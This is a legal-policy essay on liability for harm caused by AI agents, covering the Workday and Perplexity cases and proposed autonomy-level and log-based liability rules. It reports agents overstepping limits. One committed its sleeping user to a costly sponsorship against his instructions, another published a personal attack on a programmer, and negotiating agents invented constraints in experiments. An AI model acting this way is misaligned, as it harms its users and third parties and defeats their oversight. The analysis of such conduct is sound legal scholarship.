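If a jury puts 50% of the fault on the vineyard, 30% on the developer and 20% on the neighbour, the neighbour's compensation falls to $160,000. California makes wrongdoers jointly liable for economic losses, so the neighbour can collect all of it from the vineyard. The vineyard can then try to recover $60,000 from the developer. In Miami, by contrast, Tesla owed only its own share. The jury probably can't assign any percentage to the agent itself, because the statute refers to the fault of a "person or entity".

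Defendants are most likely to revive the forbidden argument through foreseeability. A defendant who can't say "the agent did it by itself" may make the similar argument that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. The court will then ask whether a careful vineyard would have guarded against flooding, for instance with a limit on the pump that the agent couldn't change. The vineyard needn't have foreseen the agent's exact reasoning. If courts asked instead whether anyone could have predicted the particular decision, defendants with the least predictable systems would have the best defence, and the statute would achieve little.

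The statute also doesn't make anyone liable by itself. The neighbour must still prove carelessness, a defect or some other basis for the claim, without anything like the EU's presumptions of defect.

### When software takes part in hiring

The degree of delegation matters in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the federal court for Northern California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to handle applications, and received no offers. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. He claims the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

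Workday answered that the employers made the decisions and that it only supplied a tool. American discrimination law applies to employers and to agents who act for them. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the main claims because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday. He alleged that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than mechanically applying the employers' own criteria. Lin contrasted it with a spreadsheet or an email program, whose maker doesn't become an employer's agent just because a manager uses it to reject people.

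Employers are responsible for their hiring whether or not they delegated it to Workday, but delegation determines whether Workday is also responsible. This matters a great deal to an applicant rejected by 100 employers, because suing Workday could be the only practical way to challenge the pattern.

The line is harder to apply than the judge's examples suggest. If a hospital tells the software to reject anyone without a nursing licence, the software is applying the hospital's rule. If the hospital asks it to rank applicants by how well they fit the job, the software is taking part in the decision. The same product can do both to one application. Workday's customers also choose the settings, so some may have delegated more of the decision than others. A supplier could try to have its software treated as merely applying the customer's rules by presenting its own scoring method as criteria the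 customer has approved. The EU AI Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks draws a similar distinction and has the same weakness.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over can join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and the case was apparently still pending in early December 2026.

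### Whose visit is it?

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity began over permission to use Amazon's store. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI assistant that can log into a customer's Amazon account, look at products and start purchases. It does this with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. Amazon had said before Comet's launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

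Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Mondaq, Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and upselling. In March 2026 the trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop. *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* (Ticong, 2026) describes the order as an early win for Amazon in the fight over shopping agents. The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 appeals ruling that a company could not keep accessing Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even with Facebook users' permission.

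On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order without deciding whose permission counts. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the judges first asked who had accessed Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click, but only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the customer accessed the site and that the assistant, "however advanced", was a tool.

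The judges were also reluctant to adopt Amazon's broad reading of a criminal law, under which customers might commit a crime by using an AI browser. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Judge Milan Smith's view that the order "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

The ruling is narrow. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, such as tort law (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Ropes & Gray thinks the result might differ if an agent contacted a website directly from its developer's servers. An agent that works in the cloud while its user's laptop is off would contact websites this way.

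So the legal line currently depends on which computer sends the request. Network records can prove this, which makes the line much easier to apply than a test based on autonomy. But it is also easy to get around, because a developer can route the same agent's requests through the customer's device, and it has little to do with who made the decisions. Perplexity's servers determined where to click, which under the reasoning in *Mobley* might look like taking part rather than supplying a passive tool. But the two courts were interpreting different laws. The law in *Mobley* is meant to stop discrimination in hiring, whoever carries it out, while the other law makes intrusion a crime and so calls for a cautious reading.

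The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look more closely at what the makers of agents do to help their users. He warns that a maker could cross an undefined line and become the legally relevant actor, leading to inconsistent judgments and expensive defences. A software industry association made a related complaint when it supported Amazon's request for a rehearing. It argued that the ruling leaves great uncertainty about when an agent's operator is responsible for it, and that the judges overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

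Amazon asked for the rehearing on 18 August, according to FindLaw (2026), and the court refused on 10 September. The case is now back in the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law rather than hacking law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. This could matter a great deal, since the ruling depended on what those servers did.

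Amazon has also started blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, after Meta refused to remove Amazon's store from the assistant. Customers who send Muse to Amazon see a notice that using an unauthorised agent breaches the conditions they agreed to.

### Is it fair to hold the user responsible?

That message shows how attribution can burden users. The Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. If the customer is visiting the site, the customer is also breaking the terms, even though Perplexity decided that the assistant would not identify itself. Amazon has sued Perplexity rather than its own shoppers, but LinkedIn's dispute with the data company hiQ shows that breaking such terms can be expensive. LinkedIn failed to win an early ruling under the hacking law, but after a court found a breach of contract, it obtained $500,000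 and a permanent ban on hiQ's conduct in a settlement.

Critics of full attribution argue that it treats users as if they controlled their agents. An employer can interview, train and dismiss an employee, but someone who subscribes to an AI agent can't inspect the model, and the provider may replace it overnight. They add that if the user is always liable for mistakes, the provider has less reason to prevent them.

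Defenders reply that somebody has to bear the loss, and the seller is usually even less able than the user to prevent it, since the seller sees only an order and a valid payment. If users could disown their agents' purchases, they could keep the good bargains and cancel the bad ones. Sellers would then probably refuse orders from agents or require a human to confirm each one, which would make agents much less useful.

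The law already has a compromise for human agents, called apparent authority. A principal is bound by what an agent does without permission if the principal's own conduct gave the other side good reason to think the agent had it. Suppose Owen tells his software agent to spend no more than €300 on a bicycle, and it buys an electric one for €2,000. Owen gave it his account and card, and the shop couldn't see the limit, so he is bound. But if the agent orders 40 bicycles for delivery to a third-floor flat, the shop has reason to doubt that he authorised the order and should check before shipping.

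Apparent authority would protect Owen from absurd orders but not from ordinary expensive mistakes, which are likely to be more common. American agency law also doesn't treat a computer program as an agent, so courts would have to borrow the doctrine, as Article 8 of the model law in effect does.

The other reply is that attribution determines only who is bound to the shop. Owen can pay for the €2,000 bicycle and then claim his loss from the developer of the agent that ignored his limit. That would put the cost on the company that can fix the fault, but the terms of service may exclude the claim, as JPMorgan's do for its customers. He can't use the EU Product Liability Directive because his loss is purely financial, and a lawsuit over €1,700 would rarely be worth the expense. A business that buys agents in bulk can negotiate better terms, so the reply works much better for a hotel chain than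 for Owen.

Some law reformers treat consumers and businesses separately for this reason. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that drafts model rules, adopted a set for consumers' digital assistants in 2025. It is now preparing contract terms for businesses. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft published in May. Other proposals would divide liability between user and developer according to the type of interaction.

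Until such rules become law, Owen's best protection is a limit that his agent can't override. A prepaid card with €300 on it would have blocked the purchase of the electric bicycle, however the agent interpreted his instructions.

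## Proposed liability rules for AI agents, tested on two incidents of 2026

One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny technology company in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to arrange a speech for him at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland. While he slept, the agent committed him to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). A spending limit that the agent couldn't override would have helped him. The next month, another agent published a personal attack on a programmer whose project had rejected its code.

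Researchers have proposed several liability rules for AI agents. The two incidents test these rules differently because one agent harmed its own user and the other harmed a stranger.

### A sponsorship and a hit piece

The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes how Heyneman's agent searched the internet for people connected with the Forum, texted them and reached a deal after a long conversation with a Swiss businessman. Heyneman had wanted a speaking slot or at least some meetings, but the agent agreed to pay for a sponsorship, against his instructions. He couldn't afford it, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) to attend.

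He had used Tasklet, an agent made by the startup Shortwave. Shortwave's founder told the newspaper that users can let a bot draft any number of emails but should check each one before it goes out. He also told CBS News that agents are "fundamentally hard to trust" with shopping and that his company doesn't recommend using them for it.

The programmer was Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the Python programming language. The agent that attacked him ran on a setup like OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own computer. Such an agent starts up on a schedule, keeps a memory of earlier sessions and sends messages by itself. Shambaugh told the story on his blog, and *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) summarises his account. The agent's operator, who later came forward, had reportedly given it broad freedom to find bugs, submit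 code, respond to activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, and blog. The operator used minimal prompts and didn't review the post before the agent published it.

Both victims would face obstacles under ordinary American law. Heyneman lost only money, and courts generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial loss. Shambaugh would have to rely on defamation law, which covers false statements of fact but not insults. He would also have to show that somebody was at least careless about whether the statements were true. If a court treated him as a public figure, he would have to show that somebody knew they were false or recklessly ignored the possibility, which is hard when no human had read the post.

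### Five levels modelled on the British Act

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by Smakman, Soder and Dunlop, proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents, modelled on Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. An agent's level depends on the range of tasks it handles, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and how freely it can use outside tools and websites. A level 1 agent does a narrow task under close supervision, and a level 5 agent pursues open-ended goals with little human involvement.

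As the level of autonomy rises, liability moves from the user to the developers. The brief uses "developer" for anyone who builds the underlying model, connects it to tools or otherwise shapes what the agent can do. It would often hold developers jointly responsible, so that a victim needn't work out which of them made the mistake. Strict liability would be unlikely up to level 3, would depend at level 4 on built-in checks, such as requiring the user to approve payments, and would be possible at level 5.

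Both agents would probably be at level 4 or 5, since they chose their own methods and acted on the open internet while nobody watched. Shortwave would therefore bear much of Heyneman's loss, perhaps with the company that supplied the model. Heyneman would need evidence of what Tasklet could do and which actions required his approval.

The scale fits Shambaugh's case less well. The operator configured software that anyone can download and modify, and the brief treats configuration as part of the developers' work. Moving liability from the user to the developers could therefore leave some of it with the operator.

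The British Act has a single threshold, and a minister decides in advance which vehicles meet it, though the brief treats the Act as a scheme of levels. No authority approves AI agents. Interface acknowledges this and concludes that users must take more care in choosing an agent, and that developers must explain its capabilities and safety more clearly.

The brief is also unclear about level 3, the middle of its scale. Its summary says that responsibility starts to shift to developers at that level, but the main text keeps users in charge up to and including it. Level 3 has also caused most of the trouble in vehicle law.

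An obvious objection is moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else bears the cost. If users were not liable for level 5 agents, careless people would choose level 5. Interface replies that neither side should be entirely free of liability, so users would still have to take reasonable care in deciding to deploy an agent and in overseeing it. This is sensible, but it means that the level no longer decides the case, because the court must still ask whether it was careless to use this agent for this task.

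The scale is meant to reward developers for building in controls, because adding an approval step could lower an agent from level 5 to level 4. But a developer might get the same reduction by adding a confirmation box that everyone clicks without reading. Interface concedes that measuring an agent's autonomy realistically is still an open research problem, since the result depends on the agent's tools and users as well as its abilities.

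### Levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines each level by what the user does, which avoids part of that problem.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and asks the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent |
| 3 | Consultant | Answers the agent's questions while it leads |
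| 4 | Approver | Approves risky steps and helps when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can stop the agent in an emergency |

On this view, the designer chooses how autonomous an agent is, separately from how capable it is, so a very capable agent can still be made to ask permission for everything. Feng and colleagues suggest that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate.

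A court could use this to ask who was in a position to stop the harm, though it is not a liability rule. Heyneman and the coding agent's operator were both observers at the time, and Heyneman was asleep. If Tasklet had a level 4 certificate that listed payments among the steps needing approval, Shortwave would find it hard to defend an agent that agreed to pay without asking. The breach would be easy to prove from the certificate and the agent's settings.

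If the certificate allowed level 5, it would settle nothing. The certificate also describes a person's intended role, which may differ from their actual one. Someone who approves 200 requests without reading them is formally an approver but acts more like an observer.

### How steady is an agent's autonomy?

A fixed level works only if an agent's autonomy stays roughly the same. Anthropic's study of how people supervise its coding agent found that the agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly twice as long as three months earlier. The same product can therefore operate almost like a power tool on one task and like an unsupervised contractor on another.

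An agent's choices can also widen while its settings and instructions stay the same. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) reports an experiment in which a coding agent met deliberately planted failures. In 50 trials it never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. When a command failed, it usually tried another approach and almost never just repeated the command. It finished the task more often under the harshest conditions, with four kinds of failure at once, than under mild ones. Small fixes were impossible under the harshest conditions, so it abandoned the failing tools and built something new, sometimes in another programming language.

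As the agent met more obstacles, its actions moved further from the instruction. Similarly, an agent that can't get a free speaking slot may start looking for one that costs money.

In a second experiment, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They always reached agreement, typically in fewer than half the permitted rounds, by inventing budget limits and cost constraints that weren't in their instructions. This behaviour is worrying when an agent's user would prefer no deal to an expensive one.

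The coding agent Claude Code did most of the building, running and initial evaluation of both experiments, with little human steering. The experiments took place in artificial settings, so they show that agents can behave this way but not how often they do in ordinary use.

### Judging each step from the log

Yao would not give the agent a level at all. A court would classify the particular step that caused the harm, using the interaction log, a timestamped record of the user's instructions and the agent's messages, tool calls and approvals. Yao borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains acting together through plans that fit into one another. There are three types of interaction:

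- *Tool use*: the human directs each step and decides what to do with the result.
- *Joint planning*: the human sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent recommends and the human carries it out.
- *Drift*: the agent pursues an aim that the human never endorsed.

The court would sort the harmful step by asking four questions:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
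3. Did the step fall within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for instance by doing something irreversible, legally significant or harmful to outsiders?

A step connected to the user's goal counts as joint planning even if the user didn't authorise it. If the agent replaced that goal with a new one, the step is drift. Question 4 determines whether the agent should have asked first, but not which type of step it was.

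Yao then applies a familiar rule to each type. Ordinary product liability governs tool use. When the human sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a roofer chooses the result but not the method, and normally isn't liable if the roofer drops a tile on a passer-by. Yao compares drift to an employee's "frolic", such as a delivery driver taking the van to the beach for the day. The employer isn't liable for a crash there.

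In the human cases, the victim can still sue the roofer or the driver. Software can't be sued, so Yao would let the victim sue the company behind it instead. The developer or deployer may be liable for harmful means the agent selected, and the developer would be strictly liable for drift.

Yao treats the Davos sponsorship as joint planning, because paying was a means of getting the speech. A general request to arrange a speech shouldn't authorise a five-figure payment. Shortwave might therefore be liable if Tasklet let agents make such commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent general power to make contracts, he would share the blame.

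The comparison with a contractor doesn't settle whether Heyneman owed the organisers the 24,000 francs. An independent professional hired to negotiate can bind the client, as a lawyer with authority to settle does. Yao's rule is about tort, so Heyneman could be free of blame and still have to pay the organisers before claiming the money from Shortwave.

The attack on Shambaugh passes through several stages, which Yao classifies separately:

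| Stage | Type | Who might be liable |
|---|---|---|
| The operator tells the agent to fix bugs, submit code and blog | Joint planning | The operator, depending on how much freedom they knowingly gave it |
| The agent turns the rejection into a personal attack | Moving towards drift | The developer |
| The agent publishes the attack without review | Joint planning again | The developer or deployer, if the system had no review step; the operator, if they ignored warning signs |

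This handles changes in autonomy much better than a fixed level does, but the second stage shows a weakness. Whether the developer is strictly liable depends on how broadly the court describes the agent's goal. A court could find drift, because the agent abandoned programming to attack someone's reputation. It could also find joint planning if it describes the goal as getting the project to accept the agent's code, since embarrassing the person in charge was then a means to that goal.

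The operator's settings could complicate the case further. If a settings file told the agent to hold strong opinions and not to back down when criticised, the post would look more like a crude way of following the operator's instructions than a departure from them.

The log may also be incomplete or misleading. Yao admits that whoever controls it is often the party most likely to be liable, and argues that courts should treat missing or selective records as evidence of a defective design. They could also shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging. That works well against Shortwave, but is less useful when the agent runs on a private person's computer and the victim doesn't know whose it is.

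Yao would also require developers to add four features:

- confirmation before high-risk actions
- clear signs of uncertainty and sources
- regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal
- records that nobody can secretly alter

A court can check for these features without judging whether an AI system's choices were reasonable. Yao points out that coding agents already ask permission before taking technical risks, such as editing files or using the network. They might not ask before taking a legal risk, such as signing up for a sponsorship or publishing claims about a named person.

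One confirmation request would probably have prevented the Davos problem, but Yao concedes that users may get used to clicking through such requests. Users can also switch them off. If a user made an informed and specific choice to do so, Yao would assign that user more of the blame, but would not treat the choice as permission for the agent to fabricate allegations about someone else.

### Finding the human behind the agent

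Gervais and Nay draw on the same law of agency as Yao but reach almost the opposite conclusion. They argue that when people delegate a task in broad terms, the law makes them bear the risk of how the agent uses its discretion. More autonomy therefore means more liability for the person who delegated the task, whereas Yao would often free a user from liability if the user left the method to the agent.

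They challenge the "responsibility gap", the idea that nobody can fairly answer for a machine whose behaviour nobody intended or predicted. They first argue that courts never look directly into people's minds. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the contract because his words and conduct had seemed serious. Companies have no minds, yet courts convict them of crimes that require intent.

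They conclude that a court can treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose and attribute it to a person or company, without deciding whether the software has a mind. An agent is a "phantom" because it affects people's rights but can't itself be responsible. California's ban on the defence that an AI system acted autonomously fits this view.

According to Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when conduct counts as intentional:

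- how far the system went beyond what a human directed
- whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- where somebody deployed it, including whether the setting was high-risk

For the Davos deal, the main question would be whether the agent had apparent authority, as with Owen's bicycle. Heyneman had let the agent contact strangers and negotiate in his interest. He would probably have to pay, unless the organisers had reason to doubt that a tiny company wanted a $31,000 sponsorship. The evidence would be the messages and what the organisers knew, so nobody would need to examine the model.

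If Shambaugh went to court, he would sue the operator first. Under the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' work, the broader the instruction, the more the operator is responsible for. Blogging about its work was part of the agent's job, so a court could find that the post was too, even though the operator never saw it. Carelessness would also become easier to prove over time. Gervais and Nay argue that evidence of how agents behave makes it harder for people who deploy them to plead ignorance, and anyone who has read about Shambaugh knows what an agent with an unsupervised blog can do.

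Treating Heyneman as an employer is less convincing. Gervais and Nay reply that whoever deploys a system often understands it better than the person on the other side of the deal. This is probably true of an airline with a chatbot, but a Tasklet subscriber may know little more about the system than the Davos organisers did.

The five factors also don't determine how to divide liability between the operator, software maker and model company. Lee and colleagues, who are lawyers, caution that no court has adopted the factors as a test, though they think the factors could help both sides organise evidence. Gervais and Nay would deal with developers mainly through the law on defective design. They cite a Florida judge's 2025 decision to let several claims over the death of a 14-year-old proceed against the maker of a chatbot. The judge considered the product's design and its foreseeable effects,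 and did not have to decide whether the chatbot could intend anything.

A court that wants to use these ideas needs a way to measure how purposefully an agent behaved, but no standard method exists, according to *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026). The paper proposes assessing the agent's purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, which depend partly on how developers build the system.

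Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, offer a more structured method. They examine three observable features of the agent, each of which stands in for something a court would normally ask about a person:

| What the court examines | What it stands in for |
|---|---|
| How strongly the agent pursued a goal | Intent |
| How well it predicted consequences | Foresight |
| Its safety features | Standard of care |

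The court then draws a graph of causes linking the people, companies and AI systems involved, and uses it to divide responsibility among them. This is meant to trace the agent's actions back to the human choices that shaped it. In the main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and it launches other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. As with the agent that built Ben's website, existing copyright rules might not make either the user or the developer liable.

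In the Davos case, the graph would connect Heyneman's instructions, Tasklet, the underlying model and the message accepting the deal. If Tasklet had no spending limit, that would count heavily against Shortwave. If it had one and Heyneman turned it off, some of the blame would move to him. In Shambaugh's case, the graph would start with the operator's settings and include the agent software and the model.

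The method could explain such cases well, but it needs experts, and their fees could easily exceed the $4,600 that Heyneman paid. An operator may also have switched models, so the experts might test a different system from the one that wrote the post. Mukherjee and Chang say their method is useful to defendants as well as claimants. A company with good safety features could use it to show that the fault lay elsewhere, which gives the company a reason to keep the records the analysis needs.

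### Liability without separating human from machine

In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), Mukherjee and Chang also argue for giving up much of this tracing. They call modern agents "fluid" because their behaviour is partly random, changes as they interact with the user, and adapts to new settings. Human and machine shape each other's choices until nobody can say who contributed what. Mukherjee and Chang argue that logs don't solve this because they record inputs and outputs but not how the system adapted in between.

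The proposed answer is functional equivalence, which means that where reasonable record-keeping can't separate human and machine contributions, the law should treat them alike when it allocates rights and duties. This is a practical default and doesn't imply that machines are morally equal to people.

In copyright, a court would presume that the human who directed the work was its author, provided that person had kept records of the process and certified a final human review. Elena, the programmer who can't tell which lines of her booking program the agent wrote, could then claim the whole program. Her opponent could defeat the presumption with clear evidence that the agent had worked entirely by itself.

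Fault would matter much less in deciding liability for harm. Developers could be strictly liable in dangerous fields, and organisations that deploy agents would be liable for more of what their agents do. A company could reduce its liability by showing that it had tested and monitored the system properly. For common, smaller losses, a fund could pay victims regardless of fault, as the American scheme for vaccine injuries does.

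This would spare most victims an argument about autonomy. They would need to prove that they suffered a loss, that an agent caused it and which organisation was behind the agent. However, it isn't obvious who would pay for either incident. If Heyneman used Tasklet for his company, his company was the organisation that deployed the agent, so he might have to bear the loss himself. The coding agent's operator may not have been an organisation at all. A fund could reimburse a fixed sum of money, but compensation for a damaged reputation would be harder to calculate.

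The argument also starts from cases in which nobody can separate the human's contribution from the agent's, and the two incidents aren't good examples of this. Heyneman wanted a speech, and the agent agreed to the payment. The operator asked for a blog, and the agent wrote the attack. The contributions are fairly clear, but the people who set the task didn't make the harmful choice. Mukherjee and Chang can answer that strict liability makes sense even then, because it puts the cost on whoever could reduce the risk beforehand. That is a good argument, but it doesn't depend on the contributions being inseparable.

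The proposed reduction for careful companies would bring back some of the inquiry the proposal is meant to avoid, since a court would have to decide whether a company's testing and monitoring were good enough. But the court would examine the company's general practices rather than reconstruct one conversation.

### Developers' liability to strangers

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft distinguishes third parties from users. In the two incidents, Shambaugh was a third party and Heyneman was a user, although the Davos organisers might say that they were third parties too.

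A rule like this would give Shambaugh a defendant with money, without requiring him to show that the operator was careless. But the word "unintended" would cause difficulty. If the operator's settings encouraged the agent to be combative, the model's developer could say that the operator got roughly what they asked for. Developers also can't watch or switch off models that people run on their own computers.

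On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI under existing law over alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). The state says that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety.

Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage people from using agents unless companies have ways to manage and insure the risk. They also reject the claim that existing law closes the gap. They argue that technical systems can confirm that an agent exists and has permission to use a website, but not who is legally responsible for the agent, and that courts would work this out slowly, if at all. They propose a public registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company. Software would check each act against the agent's current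 legal authority, which the owner could withdraw.

In Davos, such a check might have told the businessman that the agent had no power to agree to a sponsorship. In Shambaugh's case, registration would have identified the operator from the start. But Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the framework is limited by participants outside it, and someone who runs free software at home has little reason to register it. That would probably change only if sites such as GitHub refused contributions from unregistered agents, and could tell which contributors were agents.
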